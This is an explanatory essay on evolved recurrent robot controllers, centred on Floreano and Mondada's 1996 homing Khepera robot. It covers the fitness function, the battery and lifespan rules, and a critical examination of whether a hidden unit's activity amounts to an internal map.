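# Internal Maps in Evolved Recurrent Robot Controllers

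## Recurrent controllers, artificial evolution and kinds of map

Researchers in evolutionary robotics breed robot controllers instead of designing them. A controller is the neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. A computer program finds the network's connection strengths by testing many candidates, keeping the better ones and changing them at random. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), Floreano and Mondada described a small wheeled robot that had evolved to return to a charging area shortly before its simulated battery ran out. They had not given the robot a map, and the score used to select controllers did not directly reward reaching the charger. Even so, when they placed the best robot at many points in its arena and recorded its hidden units, which lie between the sensors and the motors, the activity of most of these units varied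 in an orderly way with the robot's position.

Whether the network had made a map depends on what such a network can store and on which of several meanings of "map" is meant. A lamp stood over the charger, so a unit that only copied the brightness at a light sensor would also vary smoothly across the arena, and few people would call that a map.

### Memory in a recurrent network

In a network without recurrence, sensors feed hidden units, hidden units feed motors, and a given set of readings produces the same movement whenever it occurs. Behaviour of this kind, which depends only on present sensor readings, is a reactive strategy. A recurrent network has additional connections from the hidden units back to the hidden units, so that their activity at one step enters the calculation at the next. In discrete time the rule is

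h(t) = sigmoid(W s(t) + U h(t−1) + b)

Here s(t) is the list of sensor readings at step t, and h(t) is the list of hidden-unit activities then. W contains the weights from the sensors to the hidden units, and U contains the weights from the hidden units at step t−1 to the hidden units at step t. The list b contains each hidden unit's threshold, a constant that sets how readily the unit becomes active. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Another set of weights turns h(t) into wheel speeds. In the 1996 robot, an output of 0.5 left a wheel at rest, while 0 and 1 drove it at full speed in opposite directions.

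A toy case with one sensor, one hidden unit and one wheel shows the effect of U. Let W = 4, U = 6 and b = −3, and let the hidden unit start at 0. Suppose the sensor reads 1 at the first step and 0 at the second. The hidden unit goes to sigmoid(4 − 3) = 0.73, and then to sigmoid(6 × 0.73 − 3) = 0.80. If the sensor instead reads 0 at both steps, the unit goes to sigmoid(−3) = 0.05 and then to 0.06. The second sensor reading is the same in both cases, but the hidden unit's value differs because it also depends on the first reading. If the wheel's output is sigmoid(4h − 2), the wheel turns forwards in the first case (0.77) and backwards in the second (0.15). If U were 0, the wheel's output at the second step would be the same in both cases.

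Floreano and Mondada saw something like this in the real robot. It missed the charger when they set it down at rest in a few positions and headings, but it could reach the charger when it arrived at the same positions and headings already moving. They attributed the difference to the recurrent connections.

The toy network remembers that its sensor was on a moment ago. This memory does not yet carry information about place, but it could if, for instance, the sensor responded only near one wall. Recurrence makes an internal map possible but does not guarantee one, and a network can use its memory for something simpler, such as finishing a turn it has begun.

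### How a genetic algorithm breeds a controller

A working controller needs suitable values for W, U and b. The homing robot's network had 102 of them: 60 weights from twelve sensors to five hidden units, 25 recurrent weights, 5 thresholds, and another 12 numbers for the two motor units. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993) argued in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics* that people would soon be unable to design such systems by hand, because the possible interactions among a controller's parts, and between the robot and its surroundings, multiply faster than the parts do. Artificial evolution, they added, requires no assumption about how to achieve a behaviour, provided the score rewards the behaviour directly or implicitly. An internal map in an evolved network would therefore count as a finding, rather than something a designer had put there.

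Researchers usually use a genetic algorithm, which starts with a population of candidate controllers, each a list of random numbers called a chromosome. The program loads each list into the network in turn, lets the robot drive for one "life", and adds up a score during the drive using a rule called the fitness function. The weights stay fixed, so no controller learns while it drives. Each controller then leaves copies in the next generation roughly in proportion to its fitness, so a good one may leave several and a poor one none. The program pairs the copies at random and crosses over some of the pairs by cutting both lists at the same point and swapping the tails. It then mutates the lists by adding a small random amount to some of the numbers. The new population replaces the old one, and the scoring starts again. Floreano and Mondada evolved their homing robot using populations of 100,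 with a crossover probability of 0.1 and a mutation probability of 0.2 for each number, so about twenty of a child's 102 numbers changed.

Gradient training uses more information than artificial evolution does. In supervised training, someone supplies a list of situations with the correct output for each, and backpropagation computes whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error. A robot's designer seldom has such a list, since nobody knows in advance what the wheels should do at each moment. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on rewards, doesn't need the list either. But most of its traditional methods estimate which earlier actions earned a reward, as *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022) explains, whereas an evolutionary method adds up the rewards over the whole episode without crediting particular actions.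 A controller that drives badly for the first half of an episode and very well for the second may therefore get the same score as one that is mediocre throughout.

A genetic algorithm needs a large number of trials. It moves toward higher scores by what *Benchmark control problems in nonequilibrium statistical mechanics* (2025) calls "biased diffusion", and it is slower than gradient methods wherever reliable gradients exist. On a physical robot, each trial also takes real time.

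Still, the two ways of training may be more similar than they look. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) proves that training by random mutation, keeping or discarding each mutation according to its effect on the error, follows the same dynamics as gradient descent when the mutations are small. If that held generally, there would be less reason to expect evolved and gradient-trained networks to differ in what they represent. The proof does not apply cleanly to the homing robot, because its genetic algorithm also used crossover and its mutations ranged over ±0.5, as wide as the range of the initial weights.

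Artificial evolution also works on large networks. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a simple genetic algorithm to evolve networks with over four million parameters for Atari games and simulated humanoid walking. Researchers now use evolution strategies, a related family of methods, to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters, according to *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026).

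### Kinds of map

The weakest sense of "map" is the topographic map, in which neighbouring places produce similar activity in the network. Even a light meter qualifies, because its reading changes little between neighbouring spots. But the reading is the same all along an arc around a lamp, so it is not enough to determine the robot's position. Two spots on either side of a low wall might also give nearly equal readings, even though the robot would have to drive a long way to get from one to the other.

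Roboticists use the term "topological map" differently, to mean a graph whose nodes stand for distinct places, such as doorways or junctions, and whose links join places the robot can travel directly between. Jeffery (2024), in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, gives the example of the London Tube map, which shows which stations are next to which but doesn't keep distances in proportion. A metric map is drawn to scale, like a sailor's chart. It shows distances, angles and the layout of free space, so it can be used to plot a straight course between two points even if nobody has travelled between them before.

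Real spatial knowledge need not fit exactly into either category. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, let people explore an unfamiliar environment freely and then had them find their way to targets. Participants most often took routes they had not travelled while learning, and they typically chose the shortest path over longer ones that would count as equal in a graph without distances. Chrastil and Warren concluded that people learn a labelled graph, a network of connected places with local distances and directions attached.

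The psychologist Edward Tolman's term "cognitive map", from the 1940s, concerns a map's use more than its layout. From the way rats learned mazes, Tolman inferred that "something like a field map of the environment" forms in the rat's brain. In Jeffery's modern reading, a cognitive map is a pattern of neural activity that corresponds to the world in such a way that operations on the pattern yield conclusions about the world, such as the shortest path from A to B. This requires much more than activity that varies in an orderly way with position, because something must use the pattern to do more than repeat known routes. *Metric information in cognitive maps* likewise distinguishes route knowledge, the ability to follow familiar sequences, from a map, which allows an animal to infer new routes and shortcuts from those sequences.

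Researchers have always disputed the concept of a cognitive map, even for rats. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* reviews the work that followed Tolman's best-known maze experiment and finds the later results complicated. It cites two papers from 1996, the year of the homing robot. One argued that the concept was no longer useful, and the other that scientists should stop assuming that mammals form such maps. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that the standard reading of Tolman, that he turned from behaviourism to internal representations, distorts the original text.

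Floreano and Mondada use two of these words for one finding. They write in their abstract that the robot has an "internal neural topographic map", and in their discussion that it relies on a "topological neural representation of the world". The second phrase is defensible if "topological" means that neighbours map to neighbours, as it often does in work on self-organising neural networks, but this is the same as "topographic". A roboticist could easily read it as a claim that the network contained a graph of connected places, and the orderly activity of a hidden unit is not evidence for that.

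Floreano and Mondada also likened one of the robot's hidden units to two kinds of brain cell found in rats, place cells and head-direction cells. A place cell is active mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, and in rats this generally holds whichever way the animal faces and even after an experimenter removes landmarks. A head-direction cell is active when the animal faces a particular way. The comparison applied only to function. In the rat, position corresponds to which cells fire, whereas in the robot it corresponded to how active a single unit was.

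Neuroscientists treat place cells as strong evidence for a cognitive map, but what kind of map is less settled. According to *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, John O'Keefe, who discovered place cells, and Lynn Nadel thought the map was metric, innate and centred on the world instead of the animal. Jeffery reviewed several decades of later recordings and found a mosaic of fragments that are metric to varying degrees. So even if the robot's controller closely resembled the rat's brain, that would not settle which kind of map the robot had.

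### Pre-wiring, and the case against internal models

If the framework for a map is innate, the rat does not have to discover it. The equivalent in a robot is pre-wiring, where the designer builds structure for representing space into the network, its inputs or its training targets. Hafner's *Robots as Tools for Modelling Navigation Skills* describes a clear case, a robot whose network has output units designed to act as place cells. At each moment, the unit that responds most strongly to the view strengthens its connections to that view, and a link grows between it and the previous winner. As the robot wanders, a topological map forms. The robot learns which places the map contains, but Hafner decided that there would be a map. The five hidden units of the 1996 network were not assigned such a role, so the designers would have contributed much less to any map that formed in them.

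There was also a reasonable case for robots having no map at all. Traditional robots perceived, planned and acted in separate stages, using methods that Cliff and colleagues describe as fragile and needing a great deal of computation. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built simple behaviours that each ran from sensor to motor, then added more complex ones in layers that could suppress or inhibit those below. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. A stored model takes effort to build and goes out of date when something moves, while a robot with working sensors can look again. Floreano and Mondada placed their own work in this behaviour-based tradition, which makes it somewhat more striking that they concluded reactions to stimuli could not fully explain what their robot did.

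Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, have since answered Brooks with a theorem. They consider an agent that takes goals as input, each goal a sequence of up to n sub-goals, and that succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. Let P be the probability that a given action in one state leads to a given next state. By offering the agent either-or goals and noting which option it pursues, an observer can estimate P with an error of at most

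√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), goals of 51 steps reduce the error to 0.1. If the states are places, the recovered model resembles the roboticist's graph, since it specifies where each move leads. But Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the immediate result of an action do not need such a model.

Their theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, which a robot with short-range sensors does not. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption and requires less generality. But these results still concern agents that can pursue a range of goals. The homing robot's network took no goal as input, unless one counts the battery level, and it evolved in one small arena. Reflexes well suited to that arena might have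 been enough.

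## How a robot evolved to return to its charger

Floreano and Mondada wanted to find out how little they could specify in a fitness function and still get complex behaviour. They ran two experiments on the same kind of robot. In the first, they wrote a detailed fitness function for a simple task. In the second, which produced the homing robot, they removed part of that function and made the robot's surroundings richer.

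### The corridor experiment

The robot was a Khepera, which Mondada had helped develop in Lausanne. It is round, measures 55 mm across and weighs 70 g. It has two wheels that can turn in either direction and eight infrared sensors, six on one side and two on the other, which detect objects within about 4 or 5 cm. Its sturdiness mattered because most controllers in an early generation drive into walls, and a genetic algorithm keeps the hardware running for days or weeks.

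Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, put the Khepera in a looping corridor 8 to 12 cm wide and scored each step of its drive by

V (1 − √Δv) (1 − i)

V is the average speed of the two wheels, regardless of direction. Δv is the difference between their speeds when backward rotation counts as negative, and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. All three range from 0 to 1. Floreano explains in *Reducing Human Design and Increasing Adaptability in Evolutionary Robotics* what each factor prevents. Without V, a robot could get the maximum score by standing still far from any wall. Without the middle factor, it could score well by spinning on the spot. With that factor, a robot whose wheels turn at full speed in opposite directions has Δv = 1 and scores zero. Without the last factor, a robot would score best by driving straight ahead at full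 speed until it crashed.

Within 100 generations, the best controllers drove complete laps without touching the walls. They also had features that the fitness function did not specify. The Khepera's body is symmetrical, and its wheels work equally well in both directions, but in every run the robots evolved to drive with the six-sensor side in front. Those that drove the other way tended to get stuck in corners they could not detect. The best robots also peaked at 48 mm/s, although the motors could reach 80 mm/s. The network updated only every 300 ms, so a faster robot would often have hit a wall before its sensors registered it.

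The corridor network had no hidden units, and its only recurrent connections were between its two motor units. Floreano and Mondada compared it with a Braitenberg vehicle, a simple hand-designed controller in which an active sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side and slows the other. The Braitenberg vehicle stalled when its left and right sensors were equally active, but the evolved robots did not, because the recurrent connections made the state of their motors also depend on what they had just been doing.

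### The arena, the battery and the network

For the second experiment, Floreano and Mondada built a walled arena of 40 by 45 cm. They painted one corner of the floor black, out to a radius of about 8 cm, to represent a battery charger. They stood a tower with fifteen small lamps over this corner, and the room had no other light.

Floreano and Mondada simulated the robot's battery in software to save time. A full charge lasted 50 steps of 380 ms each, or about 20 seconds, and driving onto the black paint recharged the battery instantly. The Khepera's own battery lasts about 40 minutes and takes another 30 to recharge, and they estimated that the same evolutionary run with real charging would have taken about six years.

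Each controller ran until the robot's battery ran out, or until step 150 if it kept recharging. Without this limit, a robot that parked on the charger would have run indefinitely, and the rest of the population could not have been tested.

The network had twelve inputs. Eight came from the proximity sensors and two from sensors on opposite sides of the body that measured ambient light. Another sensor, under the robot, distinguished the black paint from the grey floor, and the last input was the battery level. No input gave the robot's position or its distance from the charger. The two light sensors let the robot locate the tower, but Floreano and Keller (2010) note in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* that the sensors could not measure the distance precisely. The inputs fed five hidden units with recurrent connections among them, and the hidden units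 fed two motor units. The genetic algorithm had to set the strengths of all these connections and a threshold for each hidden and motor unit, 102 numbers in total. Floreano and Mondada did not try to optimise the number of hidden units or the pattern of connections.

All 100 controllers in the population drove the same physical robot, one after another. The network and the genetic algorithm ran on a workstation, which exchanged data with the robot through a hanging cable with rotating contacts. After each controller's trial, the program turned the wheels at random speeds for five seconds so that the next controller would not start where the last one had stopped. This made starting conditions similar on average, but a controller could still start in a good or bad position by chance.

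The run went through 240 generations in ten days. Floreano and Mondada entered the dark room only to replace blown bulbs. A generation took about 45 minutes at first. Later generations took longer because controllers that found the charger kept the robot running longer.

### Why recharging paid

The new fitness function was the corridor function without its middle factor:

V (1 − i)

It no longer penalised turning, and Floreano and Mondada point out that a robot could now do reasonably well by spinning in place away from the walls. The program added up this quantity over the controller's life, skipping any steps on the black area, and divided the sum by 150 however long the controller had lived. If T is the number of steps it lived, the score that decided its offspring was

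F = (1/150) × [sum of V(1 − i) over steps 1 to T, with steps on the charger counting as 0]

Take a controller that earns an average of 0.5 a step. If it never finds the charger, it lives for 50 steps and scores 50 × 0.5 / 150 = 0.17. If it recharges in time, again and again, it lives for 150 steps and scores 0.5, less a little for the moments it spends on the black paint. Now take an ideal spinner that earns the maximum of 1 at every step but never recharges. It scores only 50/150 = 0.33, so a mediocre driver that returns to the charger beats the best possible robot that doesn't. (No real robot could earn 1 at every step. From the robot's feasible speed and the layout of the arena, Floreano and Mondada put the highest achievable score at about 0.7.)

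Controllers could also evolve this behaviour gradually. Suppose a robot happens to cross the black corner at step 20. Its battery refills, it lives until step 70, and at 0.5 a step it scores about 0.23 instead of 0.17. It will tend to leave more copies, and some mutated copies may cross the corner more reliably. Many evolutionary experiments don't reward partial success in this way. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) describes the "bootstrap problem", in which a task is so hard that no controller in the random first generation shows any success, so selection can't favour one over another. Here a controller could score something just by moving about.

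A robot scored nothing while on the charger, but this rule hardly mattered, because the black area was so small and so close to the walls that V(1 − i) was nearly zero there anyway. Nelson and colleagues note that because the charger was beside a wall, a robot had to spend time away from it to keep the (1 − i) factor high. The highest scores therefore went to robots that visited the charger briefly and drove elsewhere the rest of the time.

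### What the robot did

The average and best scores rose through the 240 generations and were still rising at the end. The best controllers also lasted longer. Over about the last 90 generations, their lifetimes increased while their time on the charger fell. This is stronger evidence of homing than a long lifetime alone, since a robot parked on the charger lasts just as long.

Floreano and Mondada then loaded the best controller of the final generation and watched the robot much as ethologists watch an animal. They fitted it with a "helmet" that detected laser signals and computed the robot's position. This information went to the workstation for analysis, not to the network.

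The robot crossed the arena in long, slightly curved lines at nearly full speed. Unlike the corridor robots, it drove backwards most of the time. It turned sharply to the right at each wall, and generally made three or four turns before heading for the charger. When it arrived, about a tenth of its charge remained, enough for about five steps, or just under two seconds of driving. Floreano's *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* gives a lower figure of about 2%, enough for a single step. The robot stayed on the black area only long enough to turn round and leave. Once it had found the charger, it kept returning, though not always by the same route.

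To test whether the battery controlled this behaviour, Floreano and Mondada started the robot from four places equally far from the charger, first with a full battery and then with a charge of 0.12, enough for at most six steps. With a full battery it avoided the charger, and with a low one it drove straight there, so its response to the same place depended on its charge. The test does not show that the robot remembered anything, because the battery level was one of its current sensor readings, which a purely reactive strategy could also use.

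The timing is harder to interpret. The robot began to correct its course towards the light when about a third of its charge was left, usually before its last turn at a wall. If its top speed was 80 mm/s, as in the corridor experiment, a third of a charge would carry it about 50 cm, roughly the distance from the far corner of the arena to the edge of the charger. A robot that steered for the lamp whenever its charge fell below a third would therefore get back from almost anywhere in the arena without tracking its location. But it should arrive with more charge left when it started from nearby. Floreano and Mondada thought their robot chose its path according to both its location and its remaining charge, and they looked for evidence in recordings from the hidden units.

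When the robot missed the charger from a standing start, it usually missed by a few millimetres, and at worst by 3 cm. Floreano and Mondada suggested that its map might be imperfect or unfinished, since the scores were still rising when they stopped the run. But the robot did reach the charger from the same places when it was already moving, which fits that explanation less well and suggests that some of the misses came from starting the recurrent network in an unfamiliar state.

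The researchers repeated the experiment with different initial weights and got comparable performance in 150 generations, so the result did not depend on one lucky starting population. When they put small round objects made of the wall material into the arena from the beginning, no controller evolved that reached the charger regularly. When they instead added these obstacles after homing had evolved, the best controllers could reach the charger from very few starting positions, even after almost 1,000 hours of running.

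Floreano and Mondada thought this failure raised a serious question about whether their method would scale to harsher environments, and they proposed evolving controllers that also learn while they drive. The failure may also stem from the original solution, in which the robot makes long runs between walls and turns right at each one. This works well in an empty box, but small obstacles interrupt the runs. Because the obstacles are made of the same material as the walls, a robot with only short-range infrared sensors can hardly tell them apart.

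### Did the robot set its own goal?

Floreano and Mondada announced in 1994 that they had results in which homing was "purely an emergent behavior". In their 1996 paper, they argue that driving straight, finding the charger and returning on time were sub-goals "created by the agent itself" to maximise a more general fitness function.

They contrast the two experiments to make their argument. In the corridor, they say, the experimenter dictated the behaviour, and designing such a fitness function differs little from tuning the objective of a supervised network. In the arena, the fitness function was closer to a general criterion of survival, and the robot's interaction with its surroundings turned that criterion into specific demands, as natural selection does for animals.

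The formula V(1 − i) contains no term for the charger, the lamp or the battery. It does not reward driving straight either, yet the robot drove nearly straight when it could have spun. But the charger affects the total score through T, the number of steps over which the program adds up V(1 − i), and the designers chose every rule that determines T. They made the battery last for 50 steps, ended the controller's life when the battery was empty, refilled the battery on contact with the black paint, and capped each life at 150 steps, three times the length of a single charge. Floreano and Keller observe that a robot had to return at least twice to last all 150 steps. A robot that always returned with five steps of charge left would need three visits.

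The program divided every homing robot's total by 150, however many steps it lived, so a robot could raise its score by living longer. In the corridor experiment, every controller lived for 80 steps, and the program divided its total by the number of steps. If Floreano and Mondada had divided the homing robot's total by the number of steps it lived, a controller averaging 0.5 a step would have scored 0.5 whether it recharged or not. Visits to the charger would have lowered its score slightly, and there would have been no reason for homing to evolve.

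Floreano and Mondada state in their summary that variable life length gave an evolutionary advantage to robots that found and used the charger. Floreano later described the general method as enriching the environment so that it puts pressure on robots to achieve more complex behaviours. In 2010, Floreano and Keller wrote more bluntly that the arena was arranged "to mimic a situation selecting for homing ability". The designers selected for homing through the battery and the floor instead of the fitness formula, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that the robot created this goal for itself.

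The researchers suggested repeating the experiment with no fitness function, simply reproducing the individuals that lived longest. Under the existing rules, a robot that found the black corner and stayed there would live for 150 steps, as long as one that made regular trips. Selection for survival alone would therefore not have favored leaving the corner. Round trips were advantageous only because the designers combined a battery rule that penalized staying away with a fitness function, V(1 − i), that penalized staying put.

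Attempts to grade fitness functions by how much human guidance they contain don't settle how much was left to evolution here. Nelson and colleagues sort the functions into seven classes by how much prior knowledge of the solution they contain. They put both of these experiments in the second-highest class, for functions that reward ways of behaving the designer expects to work. This description fits the corridor function better than the homing function, which rewards moving fast and keeping away from walls, not returning to a charger. Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots*, propose the number of terms as a rough indicator of how explicitly a fitness function constrains the robot. The homing function has two terms and the corridor function has three, so by this measure the homing function leaves more to evolution. Neither scheme counts the lifespan rule, which contributed most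 to the evolution of homing.

Both papers acknowledge that designers also influence the outcome through the sensors and environment they choose, and in this experiment that influence was considerable. The battery sensor indicated when to return, and the floor sensor indicated arrival. The lamp stood directly over the charger, so steering towards the light also took the robot towards the charger. When Floreano later moved the lamp to another corner, the robot went there instead.

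Homing can still be called a "sub-goal" if that means only that it helped raise the score without being part of the scoring formula. The designers made returning worthwhile and supplied a beacon, while the evolved weights determined the route, when to turn back, and the detour around the charger when the battery was full. The genetic algorithm ranked controllers only by score, so it would have favoured a map in the hidden units and a well-tuned set of reflexes equally, provided both brought the robot back in time.

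## The map found in the homing robot's hidden units

A map and a set of good reflexes could have earned the same score, so Floreano and Mondada examined the five hidden units of the best controller from the last generation. They recorded the units while the robot drove freely, and again while it stood at fixed points with the network's recurrent input frozen. The pattern they called a map appeared only in the recordings made at fixed points.

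### Recordings from the moving robot

Floreano and Mondada labelled the hidden units v_h0 to v_h4. At every step, the workstation stored each unit's activity and the robot's position. They then plotted the activity along the robot's path, using darker squares for higher values.

The robot took quite different paths from the same starting point because of sensor noise, friction and the varying state of the recurrent connections, but its hidden units showed some regularities across runs. Units v_h0 and v_h2 were highly active almost all the time, and their activity dropped only when the robot approached a wall, so the researchers thought they handled straight driving and obstacle avoidance. The activity of v_h1 changed briefly after each turn, and that of v_h3 rose slightly when the battery was low.

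The activity of unit v_h4 stayed low and constant, except for two steps after each turn, until the battery reached a critical level. Its activity then rose steadily until the robot reached the charger. Floreano and Mondada concluded that v_h4 monitored the battery and contributed to planning the last part of the route.

The researchers report that v_h4 also followed the battery level in a run with the lamp off, so it is unlikely that v_h4 was simply responding to the growing brightness as the robot approached the lamp in those last steps. In the dark, the robot still drove across the arena and turned at the walls, though its paths were more curved. It spent its last 18 steps driving in circles in the middle of the arena, and the researchers think it was probably searching for a light. Eighteen steps are 36% of a full charge, which fits their estimate that the robot began to head home with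 about a third of its charge left.

The robot did not drive towards the charger when the lamp was off from the start of the run. This does not show that it lacked a map of where the charger was in relation to the walls, because the four walls are alike to an infrared sensor, and without the lamp even a robot with a good map could not have located itself. Switching the lamp off halfway through a trip would have been a fairer test of whether the robot kept track of its position.

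Floreano and Mondada also cut all the recurrent connections, and the robot could no longer even navigate properly. The controller depended on these connections, but not necessarily for memory. Cutting them sets U to 0 in the update rule h(t) = sigmoid(W s(t) + U h(t−1) + b). Suppose the recurrent term, U h(t−1), had been adding about 2 to a unit's input at every step, and the rest of its input came to −1. The cut would lower the unit's activity from sigmoid(1) = 0.73 to sigmoid(−1) = 0.27. That could disrupt the robot's driving even if the recurrent term had been constant and so had carried no information about the past.

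A cleaner test would replace the recurrent term with its average and then let the robot drive. This would remove the memory but keep the constant part of the input. Floreano and Mondada used this method, but only on a stationary robot.

### One reading at each place

Holding part of a network's input at a fixed value while measuring the rest is called clamping. Floreano and Mondada clamped the signal from the recurrent connections to the average activity of the units. They then set the robot down at regularly spaced points in the arena and read each hidden unit's activity once at every point. They did this in four conditions, with the robot facing either the lamp or the opposite corner, and with its battery either full or low. (They defined "facing" by the direction in which the robot usually drove, which was backwards.)

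The researchers drew four contour maps for each hidden unit by joining points of equal activity. The maps of v_h4 were the clearest. When the robot faced away from the lamp, the contours formed a regular pattern oriented towards the charger. When it faced the lamp, the pattern was completely different and less regular, though they could still make out the charger and "a sort of gate" in front of it. The gate opened in the direction from which the robot usually approached. Unit v_h3 had a similar pattern to v_h4. The other units, except v_h0, were also ordered by position, but less precisely, and most did not depend on heading.

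The maps of v_h4 changed little with battery level, which is odd because the unit's activity rose as the battery ran down. Floreano and Mondada concluded that v_h4 had two roles and that each way of measuring it hid one of them. Recurrent activity hid the map while the robot drove, and clamping that activity hid the battery signal.

The update rule supports the claim about the battery. With the recurrent input clamped, the battery level can affect v_h4 only through the direct connection from the battery sensor. If a large change in battery level barely changed v_h4, that connection probably contributed little to the rise during driving, which must have built up through the recurrent connections over several steps.

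It is harder to see how the robot could have used a hidden map. The motor units receive the hidden units' actual activity at each step. For most of a trip, v_h4 had the same low activity wherever the robot was, so it gave the motor units little information about location. Perhaps strong connections amplified small differences, or several units together encoded the location. But the contour maps were made with all recurrent signals set to their averages, and the network may never have been in that state while the robot was driving.

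Floreano and Mondada report in a footnote that they tried to combine the two kinds of measurement. They disconnected the motors, left the recurrent connections working, and recorded the units for a few seconds at every location. All the units fell into cycles of activity unrelated to the robot's position, heading or battery level. The orderly pattern from the clamped test was gone, although the sensors supplied the same kind of information. This does not rule out a map, because the network had evolved to drive wheels whose movements changed its sensor readings, and holding the robot still broke that loop. But a map appeared only when the researchers froze the recurrent part of the network, its only means of memory.

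The researchers likened v_h4 to the rat's place cells and head-direction cells. They took its maps as evidence that an internal representation came between stimulus and reaction. Citing Tolman, they noted that psychologists had reached a similar conclusion nearly fifty years earlier.

Their other accounts differ in how much they attribute to the map. Mondada and Floreano, in *Evolution of neural control structures*, show a hidden unit whose activity is highest at the charger and describe this as basic information about the charger's location. But they add that this information was "not sufficient" for complete and correct navigation, which also needed the collision sensors and the robot's own movements. In 2010, Floreano and Keller made the stronger claim that the robots had evolved a neuronal representation of the environment that let them combine their location with their battery level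 to time their return.

### What a clamped unit can respond to

With the recurrent input clamped, the update rule becomes

h = sigmoid(W s + U a + b)

where a is the list of average activities. U, a and b are the same wherever the robot stands, so h can change only if the present sensor readings s change. Nothing the robot sensed or did earlier can affect the result. A map measured in this way therefore cannot show that the robot does more than react to present stimuli, because a clamped unit does nothing else.

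Few of the twelve readings vary over most of the arena. Within each map the battery level is fixed, and the floor sensor changes only over the black paint. The proximity sensors reach about 5 cm and the robot's radius is just under 3 cm, so these sensors cannot detect a wall in a central area of roughly 24 by 29 cm. Apart from noise, only the two ambient-light sensors vary there, so the light must determine the contours of v_h4 across the middle of the arena.

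K-Team's *Khepera User Manual* (1999) includes typical measurements from these sensors. The reading is about 450 in the dark and falls as the light gets brighter. It depends on the distance to the lamp and on the angle between the lamp and the robot's heading. Even a light meter's readings form a topographic map, because they vary smoothly with position. A weighted sum of such readings, passed through a sigmoid, also varies smoothly, so almost any choice of weights would produce a topographic map too.

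An example with a hidden unit that has never evolved shows this. Its weights are random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, as in the first generation. In this example, its weight is 0.4 from the front light sensor and −0.3 from the back one, and all its other inputs, including the clamped one, add up to 0. The rescaled light readings run from 0 (dark) to 1 (very bright). The sensor facing the lamp gives the invented readings in the table, and the sensor facing away reads 0.

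| Distance from lamp | Light reading | Activity when facing the lamp | Activity when facing away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.8 | 0.579 | 0.440 |
| 20 cm | 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.463 |
| 30 cm | 0.3 | 0.530 | 0.478 |
| 40 cm | 0.2 | 0.520 | 0.485 |

At 10 cm, for example, the unit's activity is sigmoid(0.4 × 0.8) = 0.579 when the robot faces the lamp and sigmoid(−0.3 × 0.8) = 0.440 when it faces away. The activity changes steadily with distance, so the contours bend around the lamp. The charger is under the lamp, so the map also appears to be oriented towards the charger. Turning the robot round reverses the slope because the light now reaches the other sensor, whose weight has the opposite sign. If the unit also had a very small weight from the battery sensor, its maps for a full and a low battery would be almost the same.

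So a random unit can have an orderly map that depends on heading and hardly depends on the battery. It does not reproduce everything Floreano and Mondada found, because its activity varies by only about 0.06 across the arena and it has no gate. But evolution did not limit the size of the weights, and a weight of 4 with a constant input of −2 would make the activity fall from 0.77 at 10 cm to 0.23 at 40 cm. The gate might also come from present sensor readings, since the proximity sensors detect the walls on either side of the charger at close range.

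### The missing control

The 1996 experiment did not include a comparison with networks that had not evolved. Floreano and Mondada could have loaded random networks from the first generation into the robot, clamped their recurrent inputs and measured them at the same points. They could also have shuffled the evolved weights among the connections, which would have kept the sizes of the weights but removed their evolved arrangement. If the maps of v_h4 had been clearly more regular than those of the random and shuffled networks, or better aligned with the charger, evolution would have had a part in making them. Otherwise, the lamp and the sensors would have been enough to explain them.

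They did not report such a comparison, so the argument from the update rule casts doubt on their inference but does not refute it. Evolution may well have tuned the weights so that v_h4 turned raw light readings into something more useful for reaching the charger. A topographic map also does not have to be a memory. But if v_h4 had only a map that was not a memory, a reactive strategy could have used it just as well.

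An earlier simulation adds to the doubt. In *Rats, nets, maps, and the emergence of place cells*, Treves, Miglino and Parisi (1992) found units resembling place cells in simulated agents, and they stressed how easily such units emerge in any minimal circuit adapted to simple navigation tasks. Floreano and Mondada point out that the activity patterns in that simulation resemble their own maps of v_h4. They also describe its network as simple and feed-forward, so it had no recurrent connections and no memory. If a purely reactive network can produce such patterns, finding them in the homing robot is weak evidence that the robot was doing more than reacting to its current input.

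Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about real place cells. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* reports that when researchers fed views of a virtual room into networks built to recognise objects, many units met criteria that neuroscientists use to identify place cells and head-direction cells, even in untrained networks. One peer reviewer agreed that this was an important null hypothesis, but replied that researchers must also show that the cells recorded in animals are no better than the control. The same standard applies to the homing robot, since nobody can tell from the update rule alone how orderly the maps of random networks would have been in that arena.

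The reviewers' other objections show how much v_h4 differs from the rat cells. One reviewer noted that the activity of most head-direction cells varies only weakly with the animal's location, whereas that of v_h4 varied a great deal. Another pointed out that several types of spatial cell keep their spatial tuning in the dark. With the lamp off and the recurrent input clamped, v_h4 would have had the same activity everywhere in the middle of the arena, because no sensor reading would have varied there.

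Clamping could also have hidden a real map. In *Learning Slow Features with Reservoir Computing for Biologically-inspired Robot Localization*, Antonelo and Schrauwen fed a robot's short-range distance readings into a recurrent network whose random weights never changed. They then trained two further layers on the network's activity, without using the robot's position, and obtained units that were active only in particular places. The recurrent network was essential, mainly because some places had similar sensor readings. Its activity still reflected readings from a few moments earlier, which helped to distinguish those places.

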